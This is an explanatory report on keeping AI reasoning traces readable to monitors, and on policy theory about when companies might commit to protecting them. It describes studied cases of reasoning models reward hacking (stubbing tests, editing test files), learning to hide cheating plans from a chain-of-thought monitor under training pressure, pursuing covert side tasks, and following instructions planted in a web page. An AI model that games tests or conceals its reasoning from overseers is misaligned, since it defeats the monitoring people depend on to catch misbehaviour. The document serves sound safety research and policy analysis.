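# Commitments to keep AI reasoning traces monitorable, and the policy window for making them

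## How reading a model's reasoning works, and how training can defeat it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers a question or takes an action. Researchers call that text a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. AI companies read their own models' traces, usually with the help of a second AI model, to catch cheating, sabotage and other misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from what a model produces whether it is misbehaving. It depends on how a company trains and designs its models, and some methods that make models cheaper or more capable also make the traces less informative. The restraint companies have shown so far has been largely voluntary. Whether it can become a lasting commitment is a policy question, but the answer depends on technical facts about where the traces come from and what can make them less informative.

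### Why models write their reasoning down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the one below it. The model then adds the token to the text and starts again at the bottom of the stack. It can do many computations in parallel within one pass, but it can't send a result from near the top back down for more work unless it writes that result into the text, where the next pass can use it.

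A transformer runs out of layers on a long problem in which each step needs the answer to the step before. It then has to write down an intermediate result, read it back and carry on, much as a person does long division on paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that for sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory. It added that people can by default understand what the model writes there, because the model first learned language by imitating human text.

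Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) put numbers on the memory argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can run without passing through something readable such as a written token. They calculated upper bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models of 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model's bound is only about 2.6 times as high even though the model is 27 times the size, so scaling up a transformer does little to reduce its need to write out intermediate steps.

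Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues call this propensity, as opposed to necessity, and trust it less because it can change with training or once a model detects that someone is reading its reasoning.

### What a monitor reads

Companies teach this kind of reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic grader scores the results (by checking, for example, whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the grader ignores the trace, so training reinforces whatever the model wrote on the way to a good result, even if people would object to it. The trace can therefore contain things that training would punish in an answer, including a plan to cheat. Korbak and colleagues point out that when an ordinary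 chatbot thinks aloud on request, that reasoning has been under training pressure to look helpful and harmless, like the rest of its output.

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a typical example from OpenAI's training runs. A model had to write a complicated function. It worked out that the tests checked only for successful completion, so it wrote only "return true". The test results would show a pass, but the trace contained the plan in English. Once a monitor flags such a case, the company can block the response, substitute a safer action or send it to a person for review.

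Misbehavior is often explicit in reasoning traces. Korbak and colleagues collected lines such as "Let's hack" and, from a model that had followed instructions hidden in a web page, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". They note that traces can also reveal that a model has detected that it is being tested, or that a benchmark has a bug.

OpenAI states on its alignment blog that it already uses such monitoring on frontier models in training and on agents working inside the company. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and none at the highest level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. It also flagged every interaction that employees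 had reported separately. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because employees can report only what they see, and traces matter most for detecting what employees miss.

A trace can be useful even though it is an incomplete record of a model's computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions. The model has to need its trace for complex reasoning. The trace has to be in readable language and reflect the computation the model actually performed. The monitor has to catch the harmful behaviour, and reading the trace has to add to what the monitor could learn from the model's actions alone. If an early condition fails, the later ones hardly matter.

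### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

Much of the later argument rests on one study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. Readers often confuse its two parts, which have quite different set-ups.

In the realistic part, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older model, monitor a frontier reasoning model as it trained on coding tasks. GPT-4o could see the trace, the actions and the final response. It caught a good deal of reward hacking, the researchers' term for earning the score without doing the task. In one case, The Decoder reports, the model built a dummy version of Pandas, a widely used data-analysis library, and replaced 19 project files with such dummies until all the tests passed. Two other tricks spread to nearly every training environment, and staff had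 to close the loopholes by hand. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary, identifies them as a command that ended the program early and one that made the testing software skip the test. The researchers reported, in a summary the commentary reproduces, that reading the trace was far more accurate than watching actions alone.

The second part tested penalising the model when a monitor spotted a plan to cheat. The researchers used a simpler environment in which the model could easily cheat by editing the test cases, although its instructions forbade that. The monitor read only the trace. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing, and 0 otherwise.

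The penalty worked at first. With modest amounts of training, the model became more capable and cheated no more than a model trained without the penalty. Further into training, it kept editing tests but wrote harmless-looking traces, and the monitor stopped detecting the cheating. Landymore gives an example in *OpenAI Scientists’ Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired*. Before the penalty, the model plainly stated in its trace that it planned to make the tests skip themselves. Afterwards, its trace listed several possible strategies but didn't mention the cheating.

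A model can learn to do this without wanting to deceive anyone. The penalty depended on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it either by not cheating or by not mentioning the cheat, and only the second option kept the reward for passing the tests. *The Most Forbidden Technique* suggests that honest behaviour came first because it was easier to find, and that longer training eventually led the model to the option with the higher reward. The scoring rule probably made matters worse. A cheat that the monitor caught earned 0, the same as an honest failure, so the model lost nothing by trying to cheat on problems it couldn't solve. A harsher penalty for getting caught might have reduced cheating, but the experiment doesn't settle that.

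The result shows that hidden cheating can arise this way, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that would happen in real training. The model cheated less with the penalty than without it, though still at a fairly high rate, and a monitor that could see its actions would probably have caught nearly all the edited tests. The reply to this objection is that the edited tests stood in for the cheats that worry people, which nobody can recognise from the actions. For those cheats, the trace is the only other evidence a monitor has.

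Google's October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model adds more recent evidence of the same effect. In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the report analyzes a small training run, unconnected to any product, in which the reward had put direct pressure on the trace. Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its traces fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to reinforcement learning in general. Most hacks in the pressured run were still visible in the trace at the end of training.

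Baker and colleagues concluded that the small gain in capability was not worth losing a working monitor. They "strongly recommend" that developers of frontier reasoning models "refrain from applying strong supervision directly" to the trace (quoted in Landymore).

### The position paper of July 2025

Four months later, Baker joined Korbak and 39 others in publishing the position paper. The group came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several smaller organizations, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. As described above, the paper argues that models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and that the most severe harms probably require hard reasoning, so a monitor has a fair chance of detecting them in advance.

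The authors acknowledged gaps in that case. A model might write out its innocent reasoning and keep the incriminating part out of the trace, even on a hard task. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely give AI systems high-stakes work. More capable models might detect that somebody is reading their traces and obscure what they write. A clean trace is therefore weak evidence of safety when the model could have caused harm without writing out the reasoning for it, and the authors recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety work.

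They described four ways monitorability could disappear. One is the direct pressure that OpenAI had tested, where the reward depends on what the trace contains. Companies have ordinary reasons to apply it, such as wanting shorter traces, a certain style or no offensive content.

Indirect pressure is harder to avoid, because training can change the trace even when the reward doesn't depend on it. The same network writes both the trace and the answer, so training it to write good-looking answers can also lead it to write good-looking traces. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* examined this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on text puzzles while deducting reward for each use of a given word in the final output. The note also describes a subtler route, in which a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces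 the trace. Fixing training environments can add indirect pressure too. If a company uses a monitor to find loopholes and closes only those, the cheats that remain are the ones the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it.

A model's reasoning can also drift away from good English, because reinforcement learning on results gives the model no particular reason to keep writing it. The more of this training a company does, the weaker the influence of the human text the model started from. In a November talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said that models were already using words in idiosyncratic ways, though it was unclear how much this hampered monitoring. Korbak considered the remaining threat, a move to designs that reason without text, probably the most worrying of the four.

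The position paper's requests to developers were fairly mild. It asked them to develop good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that companies release alongside new models), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and deploy. For instance, a company might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, or explain in the system card why it chose a design without readable traces. But it might also reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend).

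The paper deliberately forbids nothing. It calls it plausible, "though far from clear", that supervising the reasoning itself could one day make models substantially safer, and warns that firm commitments to protect traces in their current form might hinder that. Anyone who now wants such a commitment has to answer this objection, which comes from the same people who made the best-known case for protecting the traces.

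### Reasoning that never becomes text

Latent reasoning, or "neuralese", is reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers and never writes as text. One way to produce it is to feed the numbers from the model's final layer directly back in as the next input, without first converting them into a token. The model can then work through many steps without writing anything a person could read.

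Recurrent depth is a more modest change. The model passes the same text through some of its layers several times before it produces the next token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a 3.5-billion-parameter model with only eight layers: two to take the text in, four to form the loop and two to turn the result into a token. When the loop runs 32 times, the text passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. More loops improved the model's scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically. The design is attractive to companies because a small model can do the work of a larger one, with less memory than long traces require and no special training examples. Geiping and colleagues wrote that it "appears wasteful" to reduce computation-heavy internal reasoning to one word at a time.

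A looped model can still write a trace but needs it less, and how much this reduces monitorability is uncertain. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, gave two small looped models questions that came with a hint, and had a monitor judge whether the trace disclosed the hint's use. When the models were told to hide the hint's influence, going from four loops to eight cut the smaller model's monitorability score on logic questions from 77.9% to 41.8%. But scores stayed fairly stable on five of the eight kinds of task, and looped models overall did no worse than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) likewise found that latent reasoning is not necessarily less monitorable, and that the result depends on the task and the monitor. The looped models that Wang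 and colleagues could test are far smaller than commercial models, so their result is a weak guide to how looping would affect frontier models.

According to Davies and Bearman, no company has confirmed using latent reasoning in a frontier model. However, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra, and *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts the dispute over whether that model uses recurrent depth.

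Training choices and architecture choices threaten the traces separately, and guarding against one does nothing about the other. The cheating model in OpenAI's experiment needed no new architecture to hide its plans. A company could also keep every reward away from the trace and still build a looped model that relies less on one. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) makes this division explicit. Its version of the depth measure covers architecture and deliberately ignores ordinary reinforcement learning, even where that leaves the trace illegible in practice, so a standard transformer whose traces had turned to gibberish would still score well. The advantage is that a company or an outside checker can calculate the measure before training begins, from the design and the planned training method. Checking whether a reward has shaped the trace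 requires access to what happened during training.

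## What a policy window is, and what makes a policy last after it

A rule to protect reasoning traces would have to cover how companies both train and design their models, and somebody would have to adopt it. Political scientists have long studied why governments act on a problem after ignoring it for years. One of the most widely used accounts comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US federal government. SuperSummary's study guide to the book counts 247 interviews over four years, alongside 23 case studies.

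### Three streams and a window

Kingdon found that policy rarely came about in the textbook order, in which officials notice a problem, experts work out the options and politicians choose the best one. Experts often developed a solution first and then looked for a problem to attach it to, and attention moved on faster than anyone could design a policy from scratch. To describe this, Kingdon adapted the "garbage can model", which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen devised in 1972 for universities and other complex organisations. In that model, problems, solutions and people with decisions to make all land in the same bin, and the outcome depends heavily on which of them are there at the same time.

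Kingdon sorted the contents into three streams, which run largely independently because different people work in each. The problem stream consists of conditions that compete for officials' attention. A condition becomes a problem only when people believe that somebody should do something about it. Officials learn of it from routine statistics, a crisis or complaints about an existing programme. A change in a statistic draws more attention than its level. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write in *Multiple streams analysis* that people in a country used to 10% unemployment will hardly notice it, but a jump from 6% to 10% becomes news.

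In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals, criticise and revise them, and circulate them again, often for years. Kingdon called this "softening up". The proposals that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and compatible with the specialists' values, and to have some chance of winning over elected officials. The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration, pressure from interest groups and the "national mood", by which Kingdon meant the climate of opinion as politicians perceive it. People in this stream build agreement more by bargaining than by persuasion.

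A policy window is a short period in which the three streams come together, and most windows close before anyone uses them. Some are predictable, such as an annual budget or an election, and others follow unplanned events. Policy entrepreneurs do the joining, which Kingdon called coupling. They are people who put time, money and reputation into a proposal they favour and keep it ready until a chance comes.

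Political scientists disagree about what can open a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis include a proposal becoming more acceptable among the causes. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer write in *Travelling Far and Wide* (2022) that a window opens only in the problem stream or the politics stream. If they are right, drafting a better rule on reasoning traces can't by itself open a window.

SuperSummary lists three of Kingdon's reasons why policy windows close: participants feel they have dealt with the issue, they fail to get action, or the events that opened the window pass. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, adds that key people may leave or no single proposal may emerge. The first reason is a particular risk for voluntary commitments, because a company's vague pledge may satisfy enough people to end the pressure for a precise one.

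### The tax reform of 1986

Kingdon tested the theory on new cases in the book's second edition, among them the US Tax Reform Act of 1986. The problem had been growing since 1981, when Congress created very generous tax loopholes. By the middle of the decade, they were costing the government a lot of revenue. Critics also thought the tax code was unfair, complicated and bad for the economy.

The solution predated the revenue problem. Treasury experts had long argued for removing special provisions because they made the tax unfair, and Senator Bill Bradley and others had spent years developing proposals for a simpler code. But the political pressure was mostly for lower taxes, and few voters were demanding a simpler code. The entrepreneurs coupled the streams by proposing that Congress close loopholes and use the money to cut rates for everyone, which gave both parties a reason to vote for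 the reform.

The act only partly addressed the anger that had made it possible. Voters supplied the pressure, but specialists with a finished proposal largely decided what it produced. Public alarm about AI could similarly lead to a rule on reasoning traces, or to a rule on something quite different that someone else had ready.

By contrast, specialists hadn't settled on a proposal when Bill Clinton pursued his health plan in 1993, although the problem was recognised and the new president was committed to solving it. Health care reached what Kingdon called the governmental agenda, the list of subjects that officials take seriously, but had trouble reaching the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects on which they are about to act.

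### Why some disasters change policy

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. According to *During Disaster* (2021), it could mean a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. In *After Disaster*, Birkland narrowed it to sudden, rare and harmful events and compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

Birkland's comparison showed that a disaster doesn't reliably produce a policy. When the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, public outrage at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less concrete change. Birkland attributes the difference to the intangible effects of the nuclear accident and to a political arena that was already highly polarised.

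Mucciaroni argues in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* that an event gets more media attention if it is rare, affects many people, happens in a large media market and does visible damage. That attention is more likely to change policy if the field is well organised, experts support change and the opposition is weak. Mucciaroni also argues that focusing events help weaker groups most, because those groups no longer have to persuade journalists that the subject matters.

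A loss of monitorability has few of these advantages. The first sign is a lower score on a test that few people outside the field know of, and nothing visibly breaks. A serious accident involving an AI system would draw attention, but someone would have to show that a readable trace could have prevented it, while other groups offered other explanations and remedies. Cairney and Zahariadis add, following Kingdon, that even a major event may not hold attention unless it confirms a worry people already had. Advocates therefore have reason to explain the problem before an accident happens.

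### Criticisms of the theory

Several critics complain that the theory is too vague to be proved wrong. Mucciaroni points out that an agenda, by definition, consists of things that decision-makers regard as problems, and that nothing gets onto it unless people with power allow it. So no one could find a case of an item reaching the agenda without a problem or without political support. The political scientist Paul Sabatier made a similar complaint about windows, which analysts tend to identify after the event. They can always find a window behind a law that passed and explain any failed bill by the lack of one.

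Supporters have replied by deriving hypotheses that evidence could contradict. The central one, as Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer state it in *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, is that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and an entrepreneur promotes the change. Researchers can test this across many cases, provided they decide beforehand what counts as a window, but it is much less useful for predicting a single case.

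Some tests have gone against Kingdon's claim that the streams are independent. Scott Robinson and Warren Eller surveyed school superintendents in Texas about programmes to prevent violence. Independent streams should involve different people, but they found that anyone who took part in defining the problem was far more likely to take part in the solution. Defenders reply that analysts need only treat the streams as if they were independent. This concedes a good deal, because independence is then only a convenient assumption and no longer a claim about how politics works.

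Mucciaroni's other objection, which matters more for AI, is that Kingdon's theory explains when an agenda changes better than why, because it concentrates on things that change quickly. Forces that change slowly can keep a subject off the agenda altogether. For decades, most Americans believed that poverty resulted from personal failings or that nobody could do anything about it, and no change of president was enough to make it an issue. Competition between AI developers may be another such force, because a shift in public mood doesn't remove a company's reason to adopt a cheaper or more capable design. *Institutions in the politics of policy change* tries to fill part of the gap in Kingdon's theory by including formal and informal rules.

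Kingdon also based the theory on the unusual US system of government, in which the president, Congress and the civil service hold separate powers. Researchers have since applied it in many other countries. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found studies covering 66 countries between 2014 and 2022, although only 334 of the 3,459 articles that cited the theory applied it. Some of its claims hold up less well outside the United States. Kingdon would have expected a proposal to fail if the bureaucracy couldn't carry it out, but in a Chinese case that Cairney and Zahariadis describe, such a proposal drew the high-level attention needed to change the rules.

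Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer proposed the most useful revision to the theory, a second round of coupling that separates getting onto an agenda from getting a decision. In the first round, a policy entrepreneur joins a proposal to a problem and gets officials to consider it seriously. That opens a decision window for the second round, in which a politician with formal authority has to assemble a majority through concessions and package deals. A subject can get heavy news coverage and still fail at this point for lack of votes.

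### When the decision-maker is a company

An AI company has no legislature, and a few executives can adopt a rule in an afternoon. This is quite different from Congress, though the theory drew from the start on Cohen, March and Olsen's work on organisations. The closest later work may be on autocracies, where a small group also decides in private. The comparison has limits, because a company's employees can resign or talk to journalists, its customers can leave, and governments can regulate it.

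Even so, Herweg and colleagues describe several features of closed government that seem likely to apply to AI companies. People who want to raise a problem have to convince the leadership, because they can't count on public debate to do it. Officials have little incentive to report failures that result from the leadership's own policies, and leaders who control the information can ignore a problem they know about. An AI company measures its own models' monitorability and largely decides what to publish. If monitorability scores fall because of a design the company chose for commercial reasons, the people who know have a reason to keep quiet.

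The politics stream would need the most change to fit a company. A company has no elections, so the nearest equivalents are a change of chief executive, pressure from investors or large customers, a rival's decision and the threat of a law. Predictable windows probably come when a company plans a new model or revises its safety policy. An advocate who arrives after the company has settled the design may have to wait for the next model.

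Advocates inside a company do have the advantage of working in a small political system. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) argues that entrepreneurs in such systems can sometimes move the streams, while those in large systems mostly have to wait. A respected researcher who runs the monitoring team might measure the problem, draft the rule and persuade the executive who approves it.

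Internal rules are fragile because a company can drop one as quickly as it adopted it, and outsiders may not find out, whereas repealing a law requires a new majority. Each company also has to consider its rivals. If it keeps a burdensome rule while the others abandon theirs, it bears the whole burden and gets only part of the benefit. An industry-wide promise therefore lasts only if several companies each decide to keep it.

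### Why some reforms outlast their moment

Kingdon developed his theory to explain how subjects get onto agendas. Later researchers have extended it to decisions, implementation and even the ending of policies, but because it is about brief opportunities, it gives little reason to expect a policy to last once the opportunity has passed.

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* took up that question by following major US reforms after they passed, in fields including taxation, farm subsidies, airlines and pollution. According to Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, these reforms all served the general public, had no powerful interest group behind them and often ran against the incentives of politicians or strong opposing interests. A commitment to keep AI models readable would fit that description well, because each developer would bear the burden while the benefit would spread to everyone an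 unmonitored system might otherwise harm.

Patashnik argues that lasting reforms destroy the arrangement of agencies, committees and interest groups that ran the old policy, and so change the politics around it. Airline deregulation is a clear example. The Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled fares and routes, and the 1978 act led to its closure at the end of 1984. By then airlines, free to choose their own routes, had reorganised their networks, and passengers had got used to cheaper tickets. Anyone who wanted the old system back would have had to rebuild the agency and overcome opposition from the companies that had adapted to its absence.

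The 1986 tax reform fared worse. Congress raised the top rate of income tax in 1990 and again in 1993, and later created new tax breaks. The act had closed loopholes but left in place the committees that could open new ones and the lobbyists who wanted them. Its supporters had used the policy window cleverly, but the law did not give many people a stake in keeping it intact.

A commitment to keep reasoning traces monitorable would change the politics around it if it created a group of people whose work or money depended on being able to read models' reasoning. These might be customers whose contracts require monitoring, auditors who sell it, or insurers who set premiums based on the results. A promise made only in a company's safety policy doesn't create such a group.

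A policy can last for decades without growing into the one its supporters wanted. Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare, the US health programme for older people, a tremendous political success, but it didn't lead to the coverage of other groups that some of its sponsors had hoped for. Advocates sometimes defend a weak promise as a first step towards a stronger one, and Medicare offers only limited support for that argument.

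### The policy window and the technical window

A commitment on reasoning traces also depends on a technical window, the period in which traces remain informative enough to be worth protecting. Kingdon's theory doesn't cover this window. It opened when companies began to train models that reason at length in text. Regardless of what politicians do, it could close if training distorts the traces or if model designs allow more reasoning without them.

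The two windows may therefore not overlap. When models are readable and there has been no accident, a rule would do some good, but few people outside the field would press for it. After an accident involving a model that reasons mostly in its internal numbers, legislators might rush through a rule protecting traces that were no longer of much use to overseers. The second case is a real danger because a failure of monitoring is the event most likely to create political interest, and by then the traces may already have become uninformative.

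The windows also close in different ways. Kingdon took the image from space flight, as Hudson notes in *Policy Windows*, where a crew that misses its launch window has to wait until the alignment is right again. Elections and budgets come round again, but readable reasoning may not. A developer could in principle return to an older design, but would have to give up whatever the new one had gained. The technical window can also close gradually, and one developer's traces may remain useful after another's no longer are.

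Acting early is hard because of what the British scholar David Collingridge, in *The social control of technology* (1980), called the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but can't predict its social effects. Once the effects are plain, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car, whose design manufacturers could easily have altered in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that, by the later stage, groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is have formed.

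Reasoning traces fit the pattern fairly well. While models still write out their reasoning, the harm from losing it is hard to prove, because the harm is future misbehaviour that a monitor would have caught. A developer can reasonably answer that nobody has shown the loss to be serious. The evidence may improve later, but by then companies may have built their training methods, software and prices around models that write less down.

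In one respect the problem is worse than the one Collingridge described. Losing readable traces would remove some of the evidence regulators would use to show that the loss had done harm, whereas pollution from cars didn't damage the instruments that measured it. Waiting might therefore not even produce the knowledge that usually comes with delay.

Despite the dilemma, late control is possible. Governments did eventually force carmakers to cut pollution, though at considerable cost. Collingridge advised keeping decisions flexible rather than relying on better forecasts, so that people could detect mistakes and correct them cheaply. That supports a temporary commitment with a review date, which would also partly address the worry of Korbak and colleagues that firm promises could block better safety methods later.

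### Six questions for a voluntary norm

The theory and its critics suggest six questions for judging any voluntary technical norm, whether it is a pause in recombinant DNA research or a file that marks a website as off limits to crawlers. The first three mainly concern adoption, and the rest concern survival. The answers can't be added up into a score, because a norm that imposes almost no burden may last without any punishment for breaking it, while a burdensome one may need every kind of support available.

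1. Was the problem visible and measured? Regular published figures help, because people respond to a change more readily than to a level. Visible damage helps more.

2. Was a clear rule ready? Supporters need one proposal that they broadly agree on, and it has to be definite enough for an engineer to tell whether a given action breaks it.

3. What did compliance cost? The cost at the time of the promise can mislead. A company may find it easy to renounce a method it doesn't yet want, and the real test comes when a rival gains something by using it.

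4. Could a breach be seen? Some promises concern conduct that anyone can observe, while others concern work inside a laboratory or a company's training runs. If outsiders can't tell who is keeping a promise, a company gains little by keeping it and may suspect its rivals of cheating even when they aren't.

5. Who could punish it? A regulator, a funder, a customer or a professional body can do so only if it has both the power and a reason to use it. Bad publicity may be enough for a company that depends on its reputation, but it works less well once attention has moved elsewhere.

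6. Was it written into law, funding or contracts before attention faded? A company can abandon a promise of its own by editing a web page. Ending a legal duty, a condition of a grant or a term in a customer's contract requires somebody else's agreement, and usually gives that person a chance to object.

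## What counts as training against a reasoning trace

The rule "don't train against the trace" is too vague for an engineer to follow. The same network produces the trace and the answer, so nearly all training changes the trace. Banning every such change would rule out training reasoning models. A usable rule has to identify the training that makes traces less monitorable, in terms that someone can check against the code.

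### A definition an engineer could test

Call the prompt x, the trace z and the output o, where the output includes the answer and every action the model takes. A company trains against the trace, on a first definition, if the reward depends on z once x and o are fixed. To test this, an engineer can take a finished attempt, swap in a different trace, leave everything else alone and run the grader again. A clean reward gives the same score for any two traces z and z′:

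R(x, z, o) = R(x, z′, o)

Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the swap test because the reward doesn't depend on the trace's wording, although training still makes whatever trace preceded a good answer more likely. The penalty in OpenAI's experiment of March 2025 fails, because two attempts with the same edited tests could earn 1 or 0 depending on what the model had written in its trace. This penalty is a clear case of training against a trace, and a ban should cover it. A company would give up only a small gain in capability.

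*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to predict which rewards do harm, which the definition doesn't explain. It separates the reward for the output from any reward for the text of the trace. The two rewards are "in conflict" if a high-scoring trace can't describe the computation that earns a high-scoring output, so the model has to write one thing and compute another to score well on both. They are "orthogonal" if the trace can still describe that computation. For example, a model rewarded for writing in capitals can still say that it is about to hack the tests. They are "aligned" if a high-scoring trace makes the output better, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a derivation.

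In tests on two tasks, one about backdoors in code and one about tracking coin flips, monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn, which may explain why some earlier experiments produced no hidden reasoning.

A company could adopt this framework as its rule and ban only conflicting rewards. But someone would then have to predict which computations the output reward encourages, and reward hacking usually involves a strategy that nobody foresaw. For example, a penalty for mentioning shortcuts can seem harmless at first, but it conflicts with the output reward once the model finds a loophole in the tests. The swap test is the better rule because it doesn't require this foresight. The framework is more useful for deciding on exceptions.

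### Graders that saw the trace by accident

Companies have broken this rule without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. In that Google run, discussed earlier, the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did in the passage that Cheng quotes, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, far less than the 61% fall in hacking-related words might suggest. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

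Anthropic's errors affected models that it released or used. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases, the code with access included preference models, AI graders trained to predict which response people would prefer. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

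Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate on attempts with long traces had risen from about 0% to about 3.8%. Anthropic called this change modest but notable and did not attribute it to the error. A more reassuring test replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Performance did not suffer, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words. However, this test would not detect a model that leaves information out of its reasoning.

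Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents. A separate error exposed Opus 4.6's traces to the graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces also reached the graders, apparently because Anthropic was unclear about whether avoiding this was a priority. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on readable traces, so protecting them was not a top priority.

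A ban should cover a grader that sees the trace by mistake, because the training pressure is the same whether or not anyone intended it. Preventing this mistake seems to take little work. Redwood Research guesses, speculatively, that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours and that setting up a reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. The swap test can run automatically on thousands of attempts. Inspecting 100 random episodes would almost certainly reveal an error that affects 8% of episodes, but would have only about a 1% chance of revealing one that affects 0.01%.

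### Intent, effect or exposure

A rule that covered only intentional training would have cleared Google, and would have cleared Anthropic of its technical errors. It would also give companies little reason to search their code for errors, since they couldn't have intended an error they didn't know about. Outsiders would also struggle to establish a company's intentions, which in the case of Opus 4 were unclear even to Anthropic's own staff.

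Judging by effect creates different problems. Anthropic would have had to retrain Mythos Preview without the error to find out what the exposed episodes did to it. Google had a comparison run, but only for a small experiment. Under such a rule, a company that penalised traces for months would comply if its tests happened to miss the decline. A company could also break the rule because its traces became less informative for an unrelated reason, such as a general rise in the model's abilities.

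It would be more practical to judge by exposure, meaning whether the grader received the trace and could change the score because of it. Code and logs can settle that question. Intent would then affect how severely the breach was treated, and evidence that the exposure had an effect would help decide whether the company had to retrain the model or stop citing its traces as evidence of safety.

It is hard to judge how serious an exposure is by its size. The smaller Opus 4.6 error touched few samples, but Redwood Research thinks it could plausibly have mattered because it came near the end of training, when changes can have more influence. A rule that tolerated any exposure below, say, 1% of samples would have missed it. A better rule would require companies to report every known exposure and penalize only concealment or repeated carelessness. Outsiders know about Anthropic's errors because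 Anthropic published them, and punishing every accident harshly would discourage other companies from looking for their own.

### Fine-tuning on edited or model-written traces

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward; the model learns to reproduce example transcripts, including their traces. If staff first delete every suspicious line from those traces, the model learns to write traces without suspicious lines. This puts very direct pressure on the traces, but the first definition misses it because no grader is involved. The definition needs a second clause about data: for a given prompt and output, the trace's content must not affect whether an example enters the training set or how anyone edits it.

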